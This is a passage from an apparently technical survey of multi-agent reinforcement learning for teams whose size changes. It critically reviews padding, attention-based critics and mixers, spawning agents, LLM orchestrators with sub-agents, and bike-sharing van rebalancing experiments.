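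In *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, Flavin and Sen (2026) tested decomposition in the deep Q-learning, PPO and soft actor-critic families of algorithms. They compared 220 configurations on small control tasks in which one controller chooses several parts of an action at once, such as where to aim and whether to fire. Every part of the action depends on the full state, so the experiments do not cover agents with different observations.

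A network with a shared first stage and a separate output for each part of the action gave the best balance between performance and computation in most settings. QPLEX-style mixing didn't improve on training every output on the whole reward. Choosing the parts in sequence gave the highest performance, but it took more computation, and separate agents would have to communicate to do it.

Decomposition did help PPO, although PPO does not need it for maximisation. Flavin and Sen added a critic that splits the value among the parts of the action, much as VDN splits it among agents, and used the split to give more credit to the parts that mattered most in each state. With discrete actions, this clearly outperformed the version of PPO with a shared first stage but no split.

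One of the test tasks suits this approach by design. At each step, one of two action parts is active. The active part adds 1 to the reward if it hits its target and subtracts 1 if it misses, while the other part subtracts 0.1 unless it is zero. In any state, the reward is exactly the sum of one term for each part, so the task has no coordination problem that a sum could misrepresent.

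## Experiments on what padding costs a neural network

Padding a game doesn't change its values or its best policy, but a neural network has to learn, from data, that the numbers in an empty slot carry no information about any robot. Cohen and colleagues measured how much this slows learning, first in a small arithmetic task and then in four team games.

### Averaging numbers when some are missing

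In the arithmetic task, a network has to output the average of up to ten random numbers between 0.25 and 0.75. The count varies from sample to sample. An ordinary network needs exactly ten inputs, so Cohen and colleagues filled the missing places with 0 and shuffled all ten, much as agents in any slot might leave a team. This network had two hidden layers of 32 units and was *fully connected*, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before it.

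They compared it with a network that uses *self-attention* and takes only the numbers that are present. For each number, the attention layer computes a set of weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average all the numbers in the sample. The network then averages the results. Because it processes every number with the same parameters, it accepts samples of any size.

Cohen and colleagues trained both networks on samples of 2 to 10, 4 to 10, 6 to 10 and 8 to 10 numbers, with 20 random seeds each. The padded network took longer to learn when samples could contain more fillers. The attention network did much better and was less sensitive to the range of sample sizes.

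Fillers of −1 and 1 gave results similar to those of 0, but the padded network never solved the task with a filler of 0.4. If a sample contains the numbers 0.3 and 0.7 and eight fillers of 0.4, the correct answer is 0.5. If the eight fillers were instead real numbers of 0.4001, the correct answer would be about 0.42. The two inputs are almost identical, so a network whose output changes gradually with its input can't produce both answers. This is why, in practice, an absorbing state needs an observation that no active agent can have.

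With a filler of 0, the network can find out how many numbers are present. For an input $x$, the quantity $\min(1, 4x)$ is 1 for any real number in the range and 0 for a filler, so adding it up over the ten places gives the count $k$. The correct answer is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{10} x_j$$

A small network can easily compute the sum and the count, but it can only approximate the division. Consistent with this, Cohen and colleagues also found that the task became much easier when every sample had the same number of fillers. In that case $k$ is constant and the answer is a fixed multiple of the sum. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the changing count, not from the fillers themselves.

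The design of the test also makes padding look somewhat worse than it is. Averages of a few numbers vary more than averages of many, so the tasks with more fillers also have more spread-out answers. A network that always outputs 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.0104 on samples of two numbers and 0.0021 on samples of ten. The attention network also ends with an averaging step, which is the operation the task requires.

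### Padding a central critic

For the team games, Cohen and colleagues started from COMA, a policy gradient method with a central critic. COMA credits each agent with the team's return minus the critic's estimate of the return if that agent had drawn a new action from its own policy. Their version of COMA joins the observations from all slots into one long input, with zeros for absent agents. Their own method, MA-POCA, replaces this input with self-attention over the agents present. They also trained agents with PPO, without a central critic. They ran each method ten times on each game.

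| Game | What the agents do | Team | MA-POCA compared with COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push Block | Three agents push five blocks to a goal; the largest blocks need all three | Fixed | Slightly faster |
| Simple Spread | Three agents cover three targets without colliding | Fixed | Slightly faster |
| Baton Pass | Each agent collects an orb, then presses a button that creates the next agent | Grows, and agents may leave | Much better |
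| Dungeon Escape | One of five agents sacrifices itself to get a key for the others | Shrinks | Much better |

COMA eventually found the best policy in both games with changing teams, but its results varied more between runs. Early in training, it learned more slowly than PPO, which never found the best policy in any of the four games.

The two games with fixed teams act as a rough control. Neither method needs padding there, so MA-POCA's small lead in these games must have another cause. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the critics handle the order of the agents. An attention network gives the same value regardless of order, while COMA's critic has to learn this separately for each order. Three agents have 6 possible orders and five have 120. Baton Pass ends after 20 orbs, so it can involve up to 20 agents, and a critic with a slot for each would start with 19 empty slots.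 Some of MA-POCA's larger lead in the changing games may therefore come from the order of the agents instead of the fillers. The experiment compares two complete critics, so it doesn't separate these effects.

### Where the cost falls in value decomposition

COMA's critic takes all slots as one input, whereas VDN only adds up the agents' utilities. This sum has no weights to train and doesn't need the division that made averaging hard, so the slow learning of COMA's critic isn't evidence against padding VDN's sum.

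Padding can still slow VDN if each agent's observation lists every slot. In the foraging game of Sharma and colleagues, for example, raising the cap from four agents to 40 would lengthen each observation from 38 numbers to 254. If only four agents were present, 216 of those numbers would be padding for absent agents.

If these numbers are all zeros, the weights that multiply them receive no gradient. As with one-hot slot identities, the weights for a rarely used slot stay close to their random starting values, so a robot that appears there changes its teammates' utilities arbitrarily. Assigning robots to random slots gives all the weights some training, but the network still has to learn the same thing separately for each slot, as the padded network did with its ten shuffled numbers.

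Padding can slow learning in more parts of QMIX, because the mixer's weights are tied to slots and the hypernetworks take the full state as input, which may also include every slot.

### Attention in the mixer

*Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version of QMIX without fixed slots. Each agent's utility network applies attention to the units the agent can see. A hypernetwork with attention then produces one row of mixer weights for each agent, so the number of rows changes with the team size. The weights are non-negative, as in ordinary QMIX, so each agent can still choose its own best action.

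Their full method, REFIL, adds a second training task. At the start of each episode, the learner randomly splits all the units into two groups. Each agent then computes one utility using only the units in its own group and another using only those in the other group. For a team of four, the mixer combines eight utilities, and the learner trains the result towards the same target as the ordinary joint value. The total loss is

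$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{all units}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{random groups}}$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. The agents use the groups only in training.

Splitting the units into random groups is meant to teach agents which units they can ignore. If two robots meet at a crossing, the best way to pass usually doesn't depend on what eight others are doing at the far end of the warehouse. A random split sometimes puts just those two robots in a group, so the network can learn about the crossing without the other eight. But agents trained only on random groups, with $\lambda = 1$, learned almost nothing, because they still have to act on everything they see.

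Iqbal and colleagues tested this idea in a game where eight agents are divided into two groups, and each group has to gather in one cell. Splitting the agents by their true groups improved little on QMIX with attention alone. Random splits did better, and random splits within the true groups did best. So the benefit came largely from training on many different small groups, not only from identifying which agents matter.

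They then changed the StarCraft benchmark so that each side had between three and eight units, with a different mix in each battle. As in the original, units could die during a battle, but no new ones joined. Over six runs on each of three settings, REFIL won more battles than any of the alternatives, which included QMIX and VDN with attention, and a QMIX that averages the information about all visible units.

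A version of REFIL that sums its utilities did much worse than the full method, and worse than VDN with attention but no random groups. Iqbal and colleagues attribute this to missing context, since a utility based on half the units may be accurate or badly wrong depending on what the other half is doing. QMIX's mixer has access to the full state and can give such a utility less weight, but a sum always counts it in full. So a designer can't expect REFIL's extra training task to help a plain VDN.

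These experiments don't measure how much padding hurts performance, because they don't test QMIX with padding on the maps where teams vary. REFIL's lead over QMIX with attention shows how much the random groups help. The modified benchmark also keeps some padding, since every agent has as many attack actions as the largest possible number of enemies. REFIL's extra task also slows training, which takes about 24 hours for ten million steps, compared with 16 hours for QMIX with attention.

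### Leaving dead units out of the mixer

Chai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *UNMAS*, start from the objection that the usual StarCraft mixers still include utilities for dead units, which may distort the joint value. Their mixer uses only living units:

$$Q_{tot} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in L(s)} k_i\, f_s(Q_i) + v(s)$$

Here $n$ is the number of living units and $f_s$ is a function that never falls when the utility rises. All units share $f_s$, but it can change with the state. The weight $k_i$ is positive and depends on the state and agent $i$'s observation, and $v$ depends only on the state. The mixer is therefore monotonic, like QMIX's, but none of its parameters is tied to a particular slot.

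The agents' own networks also adapt to the number of enemies. One part scores actions such as moving, and another scores each living enemy as a target. When one of three enemies dies, an agent's list of scored actions shrinks from nine to eight.

The table gives the percentage of battles won after two million training steps, averaged over three runs:

| StarCraft map | VDN | QMIX | UNMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
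| 3 marines on each side | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| 8 marines on each side | 97 | 98 | 97 |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 92 | 98 | 96 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 63 | 95 | 98 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 73 | 72 | 82 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

UNMAS did clearly better than QMIX on the two maps where the enemy has an extra unit. On the other maps the two performed similarly, and QMIX won nearly every battle even though it included dead units.

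Chai and colleagues also removed parts of UNMAS one at a time. Setting all the weights $k_i$ to 1 lowered win rates, as did removing $v$. Win rates fell much further when the scores for attack targets no longer used the agent's history. This last change doesn't involve dead units, so much of UNMAS's advantage may come from the way its agents evaluate targets. Chai and colleagues didn't test a version with dead units put back into the mixer. UNMAS also keeps some padding. In the map with three marines on each side, part of each agent's observation has fixed places for two teammates and three enemies.

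An experimenter could test the effect of padding directly by training the same method with caps of 10, 20 and 40 on a task that never has more than ten robots. Any difference in learning speed would come from the empty slots. Neither Iqbal and colleagues nor Chai and colleagues ran such a test, and Cohen and colleagues didn't test value decomposition.

### Networks that average can lose the size of the team

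Attention over present agents is one kind of *permutation-invariant* network, whose output stays the same when agents swap places. The simplest such networks encode each agent with a shared network, then add or average the results. The choice between adding and averaging matters when the team size changes.

Suppose one warehouse has two robots with observations A and B, and another has four, two with observation A and two with B. The average is the same for both teams. Self-attention also gives the same result for both, because its weights add up to 1 and each robot in a matching pair gets half the weight that the single robot had. This helps in the arithmetic task, since 0.3 and 0.7 have the same average as 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. But if each robot adds 5 to the joint value, the joint values are 10 and 20, and a network that only averages gives both teams the same value.

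Exact twins are rare, and the designer can fix the problem by giving the network the number of robots as an extra input. UNMAS divides by the number of living units, but its term $v$ depends on the state and can correct for team size. A plain sum grows with the team without any correction. A padded network can learn to count its empty slots, so it keeps information about team size that attention loses when used carelessly.

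### Firefighters who leave and return

Two methods from 2026 use networks without fixed slots for teams that change during an episode. Both come from a group that studies a simulated wildfire, in which firefighters on a grid put out fires, leave when they run out of suppressant and return after a refill. Fires can also spread or start at random, so the list of possible tasks changes.

The first method, *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026), rejects padding because it puts an artificial limit on the number of agents and tasks. Each firefighter's network summarises the team by the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of its members' features, then scores each current fire against this summary. The critic is a graph network that links the firefighters present to the fires they can fight.

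The PLATO paper compares PLATO with DICG, a method that learns which agents should coordinate and that, according to the paper, relies on padded inputs. On a 4 × 4 grid with no openness, both scored 12 points. With random new fires and an 80% chance of a refill, PLATO scored 228.8 and DICG 128.6. When fires also spread and the chance of a refill fell to 60%, PLATO scored 149.3 and DICG 74.4.

DICG was a weak baseline in these games. A fixed rule that always fights the strongest fire outscored it in both, earning 161.2 and 80.6. PLATO and DICG also differ in much more than padding. The researchers trained both methods on a 2 × 3 grid and tested them on larger grids without further training. In the version with spreading fires and fewer refills, DICG earned 25.3 on a 3 × 3 grid and 48.7 on a 4 × 4 grid, while PLATO earned 5.0 and 13.7, so a network that accepts inputs of any size doesn't necessarily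 act well on them.

In their work on TANDEM, Saleh Abadi and colleagues included VDN and QMIX in a similar comparison with three firefighters. TANDEM is an actor-critic method whose critic applies attention to the agents and fires present. The critic makes one estimate from the full state and another from only what an agent can observe. Training relies on the second estimate unless the two disagree about whether an action was better than expected. The table gives average returns over 100 test episodes:

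| Method | Closed | Open | More open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANDEM | 48.0 | 290.1 | 306.6 |
| MAPPO | 42.4 | 251.5 | 315.3 |
| COMA | 19.7 | 284.5 | 290.5 |
| VDN | −20.3 | 79.2 | 41.6 |
| QMIX | −23.8 | −60.0 | −60.0 |

A score of −60 means that the team never put out a fire. But these results are weak evidence about how well value decomposition handles changing teams. VDN and QMIX also had the lowest scores of the seven methods in the closed version, so openness can't be the whole explanation. The exploration rate was scheduled to fall over 2,000 episodes, but training stopped after 1,000, so both methods were still choosing random actions 52.5% of the time when it ended. Each score also comes from a single training run.

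MAPPO's scores are more informative about padding. Its critic was a fully connected network, which needs an input of fixed size, yet MAPPO did about as well as TANDEM in the most open version. The difference between 315.3 and 306.6 is not statistically significant. But a team of three can never leave many slots empty, so a network for a large fleet with many spare slots might do worse.

### Memory, computing time and the cap

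Cohen and colleagues point out that padding also takes up space in the replay buffer and in the messages between the computers that run the simulation and the one that trains the network. If more than half of a team has left, padding takes up more of this space than data from the remaining agents.

Memory use grows quickly with the cap on agents if every slot stores an observation that lists every other slot. With the foraging game's observations and a cap of 40, one step takes 40 × 254 = 10,160 numbers. If only four agents are present and the learner stores and lists only those, one step takes 4 × 38 = 152. At four bytes per number, a buffer of 5,000 episodes of 100 steps takes about 20 gigabytes with padding and 0.3 gigabytes without it.

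Attention also adds computation, because each agent computes a weight for every agent, including itself. Four agents need 16 weights per attention layer, and 40 need 1,600. Attention over present agents therefore saves little computation for large teams that are nearly always full.

A designer can also store padded arrays without making the network learn what the fillers mean. Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues note that programmers usually pad the inputs of attention networks to a fixed length so that hardware can process many samples at once. A mask then sets the score of each empty slot to minus infinity before the layer turns scores into weights. The empty slot gets a weight of exactly 0, so the output is the same as if the slot didn't exist. Alternatively, Cohen and colleagues suggest storing only the present agents and adding the fillers just before the data enter the critic. This saves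 memory but makes the learning code more complicated and harder to reuse.

Neither approach helps if the network's size depends on the cap and the team grows past it. Tang, Xu and Wang (2022), in *Transferable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Participating Agents*, studied what happens when new agents join a team that has already trained. Their actor-critic networks use attention and share most of their parameters, so a new agent needs to learn only a few of its own. When a team grew from four agents to six or eight, it performed well again after about 1,000 episodes, while training a team of six from scratch took more than 100,000. They didn't compare this with a padded network that had spare slots from the start.

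Padding is still the easiest option to build. SMAC already returns zeros for dead units, so a learner written for fixed teams runs on it without changes. Cohen and colleagues' padded COMA also found the best policy in both games with changing teams, after longer training. If the cap is small and simulation is fast, the extra training may take less effort than designing and testing a new network.

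## Experiments in which agents create teammates

In most of the experiments described so far, the rules of the game determine when agents join or leave. Sharma and colleagues instead let the agents decide, by giving each one a spawn action that creates a new teammate. Each new teammate incurs a penalty, and the team has to learn how large it should be. Ordinary methods can train on such a game if they use padding.

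### Two ways to pay for a catch

The first game takes place on a 21 × 21 grid with 42 prey. The team catches a prey only when two predators can reach it at once. Prey move at random but never step into a predator's reach. Each episode starts with two predators, allows at most ten and lasts up to 100 steps. Sharma and colleagues compared independent Q-learning (IQL), VDN, PPO and MAPPO, with five random seeds each.

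If $n$ predators are present at a step, each of them receives

$$r_i = \text{payoff} - \frac{c_{\text{spawn}}\,N_{\text{spawn}}}{n} - 0.01$$

where $N_{\text{spawn}}$ is the number of predators added at that step and $c_{\text{spawn}}$ is the price of each one. The payoff for $N_{\text{catch}}$ catches follows one of the two rules described earlier:

$$\text{size-constant: } 5\,N_{\text{catch}} \qquad\qquad \text{size-inverse: } \frac{5\,N_{\text{catch}}}{n}$$

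| | Size-inverse payoff | Size-constant payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each predator's payoff for a catch | 5/n | 5 |
| Whole team's payoff for a catch | 5 | 5n |
| Price of a new predator | 10 | 50 |
| Final team size with VDN | about 6 | 10 |
| Final team size with IQL and PPO | small, since spawning lowers each agent's return | below 10 |

With the size-inverse payoff, adding predators can raise the team's total reward but lower each member's. Suppose two predators would catch 20 prey in an episode and six would catch 40. Ignoring the small step penalty, the two predators receive a total reward of 100, or 50 each. The six receive 200, minus 40 for spawning the other four, which leaves 160. But each predator's share of the reward for catches is only about 33. If the team spawns one predator at a time before the first catch, the original two also lose about 13 each to spawning penalties, so they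 end up with about 20 each instead of 50.

IQL and PPO train each agent on its own return, so in this example they would learn not to spawn. Spawning raises an agent's own return only if catches grow by a larger factor than the team does. VDN trains the sum of the utilities on the team's total reward. Spawning is worthwhile for the team's total if the new agent adds at least 2.2 catches on average, which offsets the penalty of 10 for spawning it and up to 1 in step penalties.

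With the size-constant payoff, ten predators are best for each individual as well as for the team. VDN and MAPPO reached ten easily, but IQL and PPO fell short, even though they optimize individual reward. The strength of the learning signal may explain part of the gap. When one of two predators spawns a third, each loses 25, and an independent learner recovers this only if the newcomer leads to five extra catches. In VDN's summed reward the loss is 50, but the newcomer also receives 5 for every later catch, so ten later catches offset the loss even if the newcomer helps with none of them.

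MAPPO is harder to explain this way. Its critic receives information about the whole team during training, but its agents usually still learn from their individual rewards. This information may make it easier to learn what a newcomer contributes.

The size-constant rule also can give a larger team more reward for catching fewer prey. Ten predators that catch 20 prey earn 600 after the penalty for adding eight agents, while two predators that catch all 42 earn 420. The size-inverse rule is the better choice if the only goal is to catch the prey.

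VDN does well under the size-inverse rule partly because Sharma and colleagues rank the methods by the team's total return, which VDN maximises and IQL and PPO do not. The comparison shows that the training objective affects team size, but because they didn't train independent learners on the total reward, it doesn't show that splitting the joint value into utilities is necessary.

### Adjusting the team to the supply of prey

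The experiment on the 21 × 21 grid has no fixed teams to compare with, so it doesn't show whether six predators is the best number. A second experiment, on a 25 × 25 grid, compares fixed teams of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 predators with a team that starts with two and can spawn up to ten. The number of prey varies between episodes and can be 20, 40, 60 or 80. Sharma and colleagues trained all the teams with VDN, then tested each team over 1,000 episodes for each number of prey.

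Fixed teams receive no penalty for spawning, so the researchers subtracted 10 from their returns for every predator beyond the first two. This correction is reasonable because subtracting a constant from a team's return doesn't change which behaviour is best for that team.

As expected, small fixed teams did best when prey were scarce, and large ones did best when prey were plentiful. Twenty prey are worth at most 100 in reward, and a team of ten loses 80 of that in penalties for its extra members. Eighty prey are worth up to 400, but two predators can't catch enough of them in 100 steps. The team that could create teammates was competitive with the best fixed team at every number of prey, and it grew larger when there were more prey.

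No single fixed team managed this. But each predator's observation includes the number of prey, so a designer who had trained all five fixed teams could match the best of them with a four-entry lookup table. With the spawning team, the designer doesn't need to train the fixed teams or build the table. The spawning team also had a harder learning problem, because it had to learn when to add agents as well as how to hunt.

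### Choosing which agent to create

In the foraging game, agents and food items have levels, and agents can collect an item only if the combined level of the agents next to it is at least the item's level. The team starts with one agent of level 1 and one of level 2, and the food items have levels 2, 3, 4 and 5. An item's level is also its total reward. Spawning an agent carries a penalty of 1, and the new agent inherits its parent's level, so the team has to learn which agents should spawn others and how often.

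| New agents | Sum of levels | Food within the team's ability | Reward minus spawn cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| One of level 1 | 4 | 2, 3 and 4 | 8 |
| One of level 2 | 5 | all | 13 |
| Two of any level | 5 or more | all | 12 |

The totals leave out a penalty of 0.025 per agent per step. The best plan is for the level-2 agent to spawn once. VDN, PPO and MAPPO all learned this plan, and IQL came close, with somewhat more variation between runs.

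Per-agent learners probably did better here because the plan also benefits the parent. Agents that collect an item split its reward in proportion to their levels. Without a new teammate, the level-2 agent can earn 2 by collecting the first item alone and 2 from its share of the second. With a level-2 teammate, it can also earn 2 from each of the other two items, for a total of 8, and it takes only half of the spawning penalty. VDN's advantage in the predator game therefore may not appear in every game with spawning. It matters most when a new teammate helps the team but lowers its parent's reward.

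### A second agent only when the gate is closed

In the third game, PuddleBridge, an agent must reach a goal on the far side of a wall. In some episodes a gate in the wall is open, and the agent can walk through alone. In others the gate is closed, and the only way across is through puddles. An agent alone in a puddle can't move to another puddle. If a second agent climbs on top of it, the one on top can move on while the one below stays where it is.

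The team receives 10 for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for each agent it creates and 0.1 per step for each agent present. When the gate is open, a second agent only lowers the total reward. If the walk to the goal takes 12 steps, a lone agent earns 8.8, while a team that had a second agent throughout would earn 6.6.

Sharma and colleagues trained VDN on this game with a separate network for each agent. The agents soon learned to walk through the open gate. They took much longer to learn to cross the puddles, because crossing requires both spawning and coordination. By the end of training, they spawned only when the gate was closed.

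The agents can see whether the gate is there, so deciding whether to spawn is simple once they know how to cross. The two separate networks also learned to cross together, which is harder because the second gets training data only when a second agent exists. But the researchers tested only VDN on PuddleBridge, and an agent that maximises its own return would also have a reason to spawn when the gate is closed. The result therefore doesn't show that this behaviour requires value decomposition.

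### How much help the learners had

Learning when to spawn is difficult partly because random exploration changes the size of the team. In the predator game, each agent has six actions, including spawning, and VDN explores 10% of the time. If exploring agents chose evenly among the six actions and team size were not capped, a pair that never spawned on purpose would grow to an average of about ten agents within 100 steps. Training would then contain little experience of how a small team performs late in an episode.

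Sharma and colleagues therefore gave VDN and IQL a separate probability of spawning when they explore. This probability rises steadily during training, so the agents first learn to act in small teams. For VDN in the predator game, it ends at 0.05, and at that rate the same pair would grow to only about three agents in 100 steps.

Each training episode also had a random starting population and a random cap no higher than the true one. This gave the agents experience of team sizes they might not have reached by themselves. In PuddleBridge, it also provided training data for the second agent's network before the first agent had learned to spawn. The agents could see the current cap, which was always the true one in testing.

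Each predator sees an 11 × 11 window, which covers at most 19% of the larger grid. It also receives the numbers of prey and predators, the number of children it has created, and the actions all its teammates took at the previous step. According to the researchers, the last two make it easier to assign credit.

The researchers didn't test removing any of these aids, so it is unclear how much each one contributes. Predators probably need the prey count to match the team's size to the number of prey, because they can't count prey outside their windows. The separate spawning probability can't explain VDN's lead over IQL, since both used it. PPO and MAPPO didn't use it, but they also trained with random populations and caps.

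The added observations also make execution less decentralised. Each predator chooses its own action, but it needs to know the current number of prey on the whole grid and every teammate's last action. A warehouse robot would need a network connection to get this information.

### What the games leave out

Agents never leave in these games, so each spawn makes the team larger for the rest of the episode. A predator team can grow when prey are plentiful but can't shrink as they run out. The experiments therefore don't test posthumous credit assignment or what happens when a robot leaves and another takes over its slot.

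The caps are also small, at ten predators and four foragers. A final team of six leaves only four of the ten predator slots empty, which is weak evidence about a fleet with dozens of spare slots. All three games also take place on small grids that a computer can simulate quickly, and VDN was trained on 1,024 copies of the predator game at once. A company can't explore this way if it has to buy a real van to find out what another van is worth.

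### Sub-agents in language-model systems

Some systems built on language models also create teammates. A lead model, called the orchestrator, divides a task and starts sub-agents to work on the parts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes such systems with an extended Dec-POMDP in which the set of agents changes over time. Only the orchestrator can change this set, using one action that creates a sub-agent with a given role and context and another that removes one. The value depends on a graph of all events so far, including messages and tool calls, instead of a padded list of slots. Zhang also points out that the value of creating a sub-agent can't be determined from recorded runs unless training sometimes tried the alternative in comparable situations, or the designer makes further assumptions. Random exploration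 easily provides such comparisons in a grid world, but they are harder to collect with many language models, where a single run can take thousands of steps.

These systems seldom use decomposed values, and Zhang considers VDN's sum a poor fit for agents whose actions are free text. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) trains only the orchestrator and keeps the sub-agents frozen, which avoids the need to divide credit. An extra reward for creating sub-agents, which fades to zero during training, keeps the orchestrator from learning to do everything itself. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains the lead agent and sub-agents together and gives them all the same credit for the final answer. It averages the training signal over the agents in each run, so that runs with many sub-agents don't dominate and the lead agent has less reason to create useless ones. The size-inverse payoff similarly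 removes the automatic gain from a larger team. *Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does use value decomposition, with a trained QMIX mixer, but its three agents can't create others. They choose from six ways of exchanging messages, such as broadcasting to everyone or working alone, so each agent has a short list of actions to score.

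## Tests in simulators built from real operating records

Bike-sharing companies use vans to move bikes from full stations to empty ones, and may need more vans at some hours than at others. In *Adaptive Value Decomposition*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train teams of vans in a simulator that replays real trip records. Their method, AVD, works with any number of vans.

The records come from Santander Cycles in London (August 2023) and Capital Bikeshare in Washington (January 2025). At each ten-minute step, the simulator goes through the recorded rentals one by one. If the station has a bike, the rental succeeds and the bike later reaches its destination. If not, the simulator drops the whole trip. The team reward is the number of successful rentals in that step.

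Each van holds five bikes and travels in a straight line at 12 km/h. A free van picks one of the 15 nearest stations and a number of bikes to load or unload there, from −5 to 5, which gives it 165 actions.

### A weighted sum over the vans present

A shared network applies attention to the vans present, adds the time and the stock at every station, and outputs 165 utilities for each van. A second attention network gives each van a weight $w_v$ and a bias $b_v$. The joint value is

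$$Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{v \in L(s)} \Big( |w_v(s)|\,Q_v(s,a_v) + b_v(s) \Big)$$

A fifth van adds a term to the sum but no new parameters. Because no weight is negative, each van can still maximise its own utility separately.

The mixer resembles QMIX's, but here a plain sum could represent any joint value that the mixer can. Every van sees the full state, so a large enough agent network could output $|w_v|Q_v + b_v$ directly as the van's utility. As with a plain sum, the effect of one van's choice on the joint value in any given state doesn't depend on what the others do.

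This matters when vans compete for the same job. Suppose a delivery to station A allows five extra rentals, a delivery to station B allows two, and a second van at either station adds nothing. Two vans add seven rentals if they split up, five if both go to A and two if both go to B. If the data come from vans choosing uniformly at random, the total averages 6 when a given van goes to A and 4.5 when it goes to B, so the best-fitting sum of per-van values sends both vans to A.

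AVD includes two other measures meant to keep vans apart. The vans start each episode spread across the region, and the agent network adds random noise to its internal description of each van, so vans in similar situations may choose differently. In London tests with four vans, removing both measures reduced rentals in every region. Li and colleagues also used both measures with the other learning methods.

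The noise may also help explain why AVD's mixer is useful. The noise affects the utilities but not the mixer's weights and biases, so the biases can give a steadier estimate of the rentals to expect in a given state. A plain sum relies on the noisy utilities for that estimate. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Vans that are still busy

A trip to a station can take several ten-minute steps. Until a van finishes its task, it repeats its previous action, and its utility stays in the sum. The state includes each van's progress, such as 1/4 for the first step of a four-step task. The learner stores every step, so it also counts rentals made while a van is driving.

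In *Asynchronous Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to filling in a busy agent's last action because the learner can't tell whether the agent is continuing that action or starting it again, which is information that AVD's progress entry provides. They also object to filling in a no-op because it then gets the credit that belongs to the task under way.

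Another problem with AVD's published training formula is that its target uses the highest joint value at the next step over all the vans' actions, including those of vans that can't yet change course. Suppose a busy van has a utility of 4 for continuing and 6 for a different trip. The formula uses 6, although the van has to continue. With a weight of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this makes the target 1.8 too high.

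The designer can fix this with a mask that leaves a busy van only one legal action, just as padding leaves a dummy agent only one. Liang and colleagues similarly require IGM only for the agents that are choosing a new action. Li and colleagues don't describe such a mask, though their code may include one.

### Results in London and Washington

In the London test with a changing fleet, each of five regions has four vans from 7 to 10 a.m. and two from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. The main comparison is with VDN+, which simply sums the agents' values and uses the same attention-based agent network as AVD. The optimisation heuristic gives each van its own cluster of stations, while the greedy rule moves bikes from the stations with the least net demand to those with the most.

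The table gives total rentals across the five regions. In each cell, the first number is for stations that start at 20% stock and the second for 30%.

| Method | Two vans per region | Four vans per region | Four vans, then two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVD | 7,224 / 8,241 | 7,335 / 8,445 | 7,315 / 8,407 |
| VDN+ | 7,100 / 8,145 | 7,219 / 8,277 | 7,163 / 8,223 |
| QMIX | 7,114 / 8,164 | 7,173 / 8,234 | Not tested |
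| Optimisation heuristic | 6,982 / 8,079 | 7,172 / 8,266 | 7,095 / 8,208 |
| Independent Q-learning | 7,023 / 8,039 | 7,037 / 8,048 | Not tested |
| Greedy rule | 6,936 / 8,006 | 7,062 / 8,169 | Not tested |

Without vans, the totals are 6,765 and 7,858 rentals, so most rentals don't depend on the vans, and the differences between methods look small. With the changing fleet, AVD's total is only about 2% higher than VDN+'s, although AVD's vans add about 550 rentals at either stock level, compared with 398 and 365 for VDN+.

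The extra vans are most useful early in the morning. With AVD, having four vans instead of two until 10 a.m. adds 91 rentals at 20% stock and 166 at 30%. Keeping all four until 1 p.m. adds only another 20 and 38 rentals, respectively.

Li and colleagues conclude that varying the fleet size with demand can produce more rentals for the same cost. They compare the changing fleet with constant fleets of two and four vans. A constant fleet of three would be a better comparison, because it uses the same number of van-hours as the changing fleet. If a third van adds more rentals than a fourth, three vans all morning would also come closer to the result for four than for two.

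The Washington test covers one region in a month with little demand, and stations start stocked at 5% to 15% of capacity. Averaged over four starting levels, the changing fleet produces 342 rentals with AVD, 333 with VDN+ and 297 with the heuristic, compared with 289 without vans. With two vans throughout, AVD averages 332 rentals and VDN+ 324. With four, AVD averages 347 and VDN+ 333. VDN+ is slightly ahead at 10% stock with the changing fleet, producing 369 rentals to AVD's 367.

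In another London test, Li and colleagues trained AVD with four vans per region and deployed it with three, without further training. It did about as well as AVD trained with three vans, and better in some regions. Both versions outperformed the heuristic with three vans and VDN+ trained with three. Li and colleagues suggest that training with more vans teaches coordination that carries over to smaller teams, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

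### How far to trust the comparison

The paper doesn't report the number of training runs, the variation between them or any significance tests. With the changing fleet in London, AVD beats VDN+ in all five regions at both stock levels. If the methods were equally good and the regions independent, AVD would have a 1 in 32 chance of leading in all five at a given stock level. The two stock levels aren't fully separate tests if they replay the same demand.

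The VDN+ results give a rough idea of how imperfect training can be. In one region at 20% stock, VDN+ produced 1,352 rentals with four vans all morning and 1,360 when two of them left at 10 a.m. Extra vans shouldn't reduce rentals, because they can always choose to move no bikes. With the changing fleet, AVD led VDN+ in that region by 25 rentals. That is more than this 8-rental anomaly, but repeated training runs would provide much better evidence.

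The test also doesn't show whether AVD is better than padding. Li and colleagues argue that padding wastes computation and fails if a fleet grows beyond the cap, and they leave QMIX out of the changing-fleet test because it needs a fixed number of agents. But the fleet never has more than four vans per region, so a padded QMIX would need only four slots, two of them empty after 10 a.m. The same padding would work in the test that trains with four vans and deploys three. Deploying a fifth van would have tested a case that a four-slot network can't handle.

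The change in fleet size is also easy to predict, since it always happens at 10 a.m. and the state includes the time. Padding could therefore represent this game as stationary. The experiment doesn't test unexpected breakdowns or vans that join partway through the morning.

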